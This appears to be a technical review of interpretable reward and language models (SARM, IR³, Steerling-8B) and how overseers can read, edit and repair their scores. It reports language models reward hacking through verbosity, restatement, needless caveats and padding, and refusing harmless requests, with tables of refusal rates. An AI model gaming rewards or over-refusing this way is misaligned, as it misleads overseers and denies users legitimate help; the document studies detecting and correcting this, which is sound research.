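Here x is the internal state, which in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is a list of 4,096 numbers. The matrix W turns it into 65,536 candidate features. TopK keeps the 192 largest and sets the rest to zero, and the matrix D uses those that remain to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Because so few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will represent one recognisable thing.

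SARM's autoencoder learned from 50 million passages of web text, using the state halfway up Llama at the end of each passage. The researchers then discarded D and the upper half of Llama, froze W, and trained the lower half together with one weight per feature on human preferences. The reward is

r = z1·w1 + z2·w2 + ... + zM·wM

Nothing bypasses this sum, so no part of the reward is left over. In an invented example with two features, the reward model favours an answer that ends with a stock offer of help:

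| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of "worked steps" | +0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Activity of "offer of further help" | +0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward | | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Reward with the second weight set to 0 | | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The model first predicts that 57% of people would prefer answer B. After the edit, it predicts that 62% would prefer answer A. A developer can calculate the new prediction without running the network again, because the model applies the weights last.

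RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models prefer the better answers in six categories. The table gives the scores for three of the categories and the overall score, which is the average of all six. The "Ties" category covers questions with several equally good answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | Overall | Factuality | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, built on the 8B Llama | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
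| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 72.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| SARM, built on the 3B Llama | 2.7 billion | 64.2 | 58.6 | 87.3 | 55.6 |

The larger SARM had the highest overall score of the models compared. It led Skywork-Llama-8B, the model closest to it in size and design, by 1.8 points, about 1.3 of which came from the Ties category. Skywork did better on safety and factuality. The scores are from 2025, so they compare SARM with opaque reward models of its generation and do not show where it would rank today.

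SARM's result shows that an additive head need not make a reward model less accurate, but that accuracy depends largely on the network beneath the sum. On the 28-layer 3B Llama, SARM scored 62.5 with the head attached after layer 14 and 36.2 with it attached after layer 7. A weighted sum of features is useful only if the features summarise the whole answer, and the overseer cannot read the computation that produces this summary.

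### Changing the weight of one feature

To test whether people can adjust SARM's preferences, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset. They multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the answers in RewardBench 2. The rewards for good answers to safety-related prompts rose clearly, while those for all other answers, including bad answers to the same prompts, hardly changed.

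Part of this result follows directly from the formula, since changing a weight can affect only the answers for which the feature is active, and by an amount that can be calculated in advance. The useful finding is that the feature was active mainly on the right answers in a dataset not used to choose it. The researchers report a shift in the distribution of rewards, but not whether the edited model chose the better answer more often. They also did not train a language model with the edited reward, which is the only way the edit could affect users.

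### Reading the features

An overseer of the larger SARM has about 192 active features to review for each answer. That list could probably be much shorter, because cutting active features from 144 to 48 on the 3B Llama lowered the overall score only from 62.5 to 62.0.

The labels are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues collected the passages that activated each feature and used GPT-4o to describe what they had in common. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations". Its sample passages include a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but also a polite invitation to ask further questions, which doesn't fit the label. If that phrase often activates the feature, the reward model gives points for a stock closing line, and an overseer who read only the label would think the points were for ethics.

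Deleting the feature might not solve this. The samples for another positive feature, "Guidance and support", include a similar closing offer of help, so that feature could keep raising the score of responses that use the phrase, much as wheezing could stand in for asthma in the pneumonia model. One sample sentence, about reusable code, also appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice".

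SARM's training is another reason for caution. The lower half of Llama kept changing as it learned to predict preferences, so it could encode any helpful information in whichever features were available. Joint training creates the same incentive for concept leakage in concept bottleneck models. GPT-4o labeled the features as they were after this training, but it based the labels on a small set of passages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match concepts people care about.

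Madsen and colleagues object to sparse autoencoders more generally. They cite research in which autoencoders trained from different random seeds learned different features, and in which random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. They also argue that when an autoencoder is fitted to a finished model, its features may not be the ones the model uses. This last objection does not apply to SARM, because SARM computes its reward from the features. The dependence on the seed is still a problem, since another seed could have produced a different and equally exact account of a similar reward.

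### Repairing a reward from the outside

Beigi and colleagues consider a harder case, where the overseer has no access to the reward model. Their method, IR³, needs only answers from the language model before and after reward training. For each prompt, a new network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. If training raised the probability of each answer according to its reward, these scores recover the reward, except for a constant that may differ between prompts.

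In a test on five reward models with known scores, the rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. ArmoRM was the hardest to reconstruct.

Next, a sparse autoencoder splits the reconstructed reward into a scorecard, a sum with one term per active feature. To find the terms responsible for hacking, the overseer supplies roughly 100 to 500 answers known to have earned undeserved rewards. IR³ flags a feature if it adds to the reward on these answers and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above its usual average. For answers padded to gain reward, it flagged 22 features. GPT-4o's descriptions of these features fall into four groups: verbosity, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding.

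The sum of the flagged terms detected three kinds of hacked answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. Simple rules made for each kind, such as checking the length of the answer, reached 0.58 to 0.79.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the language model in four ways, using the scorecard with the flagged terms separated out. The table shows two of their tests. The first is the gap between the reward the model was trained to earn and a better measure of quality, where a large gap indicates hacking. The second is how often the model refused requests, shown separately for harmless and harmful ones.

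| Training | Gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Original reward with a penalty for length | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM, an earlier remedy | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Scorecard without the flagged terms | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged terms subtracted as a penalty | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Flagged terms kept below a limit | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
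| Fine-tuning on the model's own best answers | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

This is some of the best evidence that post hoc explanations can help correct a model. The scorecard approximates a reconstruction that is itself only an approximation of the true reward, yet retraining the model with it removed most of the measured hacking. During retraining, however, the language model is trained on the scorecard's edited sum, so the scorecard describes the reward in that run exactly, even though it only estimated the original reward.

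Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed, because someone has to supply examples of it. Training on the edited reward could also lead the language model to exploit other, unflagged features. A developer who used SARM could apply the same test for unusually large contributions directly to the reward model's own terms and avoid both approximations. Neither paper tests this combination.

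### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B puts the additive head on the language model itself. It writes text by filling in masked positions, and at each position it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A word's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others. The last internal state, h, determines all the logits, and the concept layer splits that state into three parts:

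h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each concept is a direction with an activity level. Its contribution to a word's logit is its activity multiplied by how strongly its direction favours that word. Guide Labs extracted the 33,732 known concepts from training documents with the help of language models. The model learned another 101,196 "unknown" concepts without labels. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at once.

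The remainder is h minus the two groups of concepts. The split would be exact for any network and any set of concepts, even random ones, because the remainder contains whatever the concepts miss. An overseer who changes a concept's activity also has to hold the remainder fixed, because recalculating it from the same h would cancel the edit.

Unlike an ordinary model with a list of directions attached, Steerling-8B was trained to predict which concepts human-readable labels assign to each passage. Training also repeatedly dropped parts of the remainder so that the model would rely on it less. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder entirely from a smaller model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 36% to 31% (guessing would give 25%), and they kept the remainder.

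### How much of the output has a name

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts explain, Madsen and colleagues define "concept contribution" as

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

with each group's total contribution to the logit taken as a positive number. The average was 0.876 before instruction training and 0.893 after it. These figures are easy to misread, as three invented predictions show:

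| Known | Unknown | Remainder | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +7.0 | +1.8 | +1.2 | 10.0 | 0.88 |
| +0.5 | +8.3 | +1.2 | 10.0 | 0.88 |
| +5.0 | −3.8 | +1.2 | 2.4 | 0.88 |

In the second row, nearly all of the "explained" part comes from unknown concepts, which have no names. In the third, the known and unknown concepts largely cancel each other out, so the remainder makes up half of the logit. An average of 0.88 is compatible with all three rows, so it can't be used to determine the share that comes from known concepts. An overseer would need the totals for known concepts, unknown concepts and the remainder for each prediction. To interpret the unknown concepts, someone also has to examine which words and passages go with them, the same kind of post hoc work that SARM's features require.

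The named concepts also need checking. In a study of 100 concepts, people judged the words most typical of passages tagged with each concept. They found that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and an incoherent one in 17%. In a second round, they rated the library's labels at 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and labels written by other people at 3.50. This supports the vocabulary, but the words came from tagged documents, not from the activity of Steerling-8B. In a test of Steerling-8B itself, a language model rated how well the words each concept favours match its label. The average was 3.77 out of 5, and 3.81 after instruction training.

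One of the smaller experiments shows especially clearly that an exact sum doesn't guarantee accurate labels. Early in training, the model receives the correct concepts in place of its own predictions, which limits how much other information it can encode in those predictions. The developers gradually reduced this substitution to half of the time in one version and to none in another. Both versions were equally accurate and had an exact sum, so an overseer could not have told them apart by checking that the terms added up, but the match between concepts and labels reached about 3.7 in the first version and only about 2.6 in the second.

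### Changing what the model writes

An exact contribution should make it easy to reduce a concept's influence, but subtracting it can also make unrelated words more likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept about academic publishing, words related to publishing became less likely, as intended, but words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because the concept had been lowering their scores. The developers now subtract only the positive contributions.

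Strengthening a concept was harder. The developers do this by adding the concept's direction to the internal state in the layers below the sum. After the first phase of training this often failed, and roughly a third of the concepts tested never became active, however large the addition. The model had not been trained with such interventions, so the condition that Madsen and colleagues call validity did not hold. The developers then added four short rounds of training to make the model respond to added concepts.

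A language model then judged the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention, first version | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, first version | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept added internally, first version | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Concept added internally, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding the concept internally made it more prominent than asking for it in the prompt did, but produced worse text. Even when an edit's immediate effect is known exactly, its effect on a whole answer is hard to predict, because each new word passes back through the opaque layers and affects the words that follow.

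### The cost in capability

Guide Labs trained models of several sizes with and without the concept layer to test whether the layer makes models weaker as they grow. The layer slightly changed how fast prediction error fell with more computation, and the penalty did not grow with scale. All four of the company's interpretability measures improved. The layer's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, and is about 4% in a model with 8 billion parameters.

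Extrapolating from the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual error was 2.72. Concept contribution was 0.876, slightly below the predicted 0.915. These are good predictions given that Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest runs in the study. But they only compare the model with a forecast, and a more direct test would compare it with a model of the same size trained on the same data without the concept layer.

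The comparison with other companies' models is less controlled. Each of these models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation:

| Model | Average of seven tests, base model | Average of six tests, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
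| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs says its base model is within about 10% of these models on average, and the shortfall in the table is 11%. After instruction training, the shortfall is 26%. Neither figure shows how much of the shortfall the concept layer causes, because the models also differ in their data and computation. Guide Labs attributes Steerling-8B's early weakness in mathematics and code to a shortage of both in its training text. The other models all date from 2023 to early 2025, so the table does not show whether the design could compete with current models.

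### From concepts back to words

An overseer often wants to know which words in a prompt led to an answer, but the exact sum does not show this. In SARM, every feature describes the state at the end of the answer, so the terms do not show which sentence activated each feature. Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients to attribute its output to the words of the prompt. This method is complete and linear, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what it can reveal about the effect of changing a word.

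Madsen and colleagues improve the method by using a mask as the baseline for each word. Steerling-8B was trained on masked words throughout, so the mask represents missing information. They argue that the whole path from the mask to the word therefore lies within what the model has learned. That claim seems too strong, since training covers masks and words but not the blends of the two along the path. Masking the word and running the model again is a simpler check that makes better use of the training, because masked input is ordinary for Steerling-8B but unfamiliar for most language models.

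In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studies word-level explanations in typed decision models. These models take a text and a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message, and return a probability for each option. Brom tested an additive head to make the explanations exact, but rejected it because it lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

SARM was no less accurate than competing models because the terms in its score depend on the whole text. Words can interact in the layers below, and only the resulting features have to combine additively. Requiring the score to be an exact sum of one term per word is far more demanding, because it rules out those interactions.

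Brom's alternative is to leave the model unchanged, which preserves its accuracy, and run it on every combination of the words in a short text. This is manageable for a text of eight words, which has 256 combinations including the empty one, but a text of 20 words has over a million. An overseer can then use the outputs to compute Shapley values and interactions between words exactly, without sampling. The overseer can also look up what happens when any set of words is missing, which can't be read from a list of Shapley values.

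For short texts, Brom found that the effects of single words and pairs were enough to judge whether a small change could overturn a decision. Measures of interaction also detected redundant evidence, where either of two words would be enough, so deleting one has little effect. The results were less precise for Jev, a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals. No method Brom tested gave reliable margins of error for a word's effect under that rounding.

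A high probability did not reliably indicate a trustworthy explanation. Brom ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the output, then removed them in that order. On average, this degraded the decision faster than removing words at random, so the rankings were informative. But the correlation between a decision's probability and this measure of explanation quality was weak to moderate, and its direction varied between models.

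### What an overseer can do with an exact last layer

When a model's last layer is exactly additive, the sum shows which features raised an answer's score and by how much. Finding out what those features encode, and which words activated them, still requires post hoc methods and experiments on the opaque network beneath.

Exact additivity is useful in a reward model because a developer can store the active features of a million past answers, try a new weight and list every pair of answers whose order changes. People can then judge those specific cases. If the edit was meant to stop rewarding polite closing lines, most of the changed pairs should differ in their closing lines, and any that don't are evidence that the feature's label was wrong or incomplete.

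The developer can then test the feature by removing the closing line from some answers and running the reward model again. If the feature stays active, it also encodes something else. If it switches off but the reward hardly falls, another feature has replaced most of its contribution. Retraining the language model is worthwhile only after this test. The retrained model then needs its own tests, because the arithmetic covers the rewards of existing answers and cannot predict which new answers the model will learn to write.

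The three-way split in a model like Steerling-8B can also show an overseer which outputs the named concepts explain least. The overseer could set aside every answer in which unknown concepts and the remainder supply most of the score and examine those answers by other means, because reading the labels would miss most of the reasons for them. In the other answers, the named concepts may still not mean what their labels suggest.
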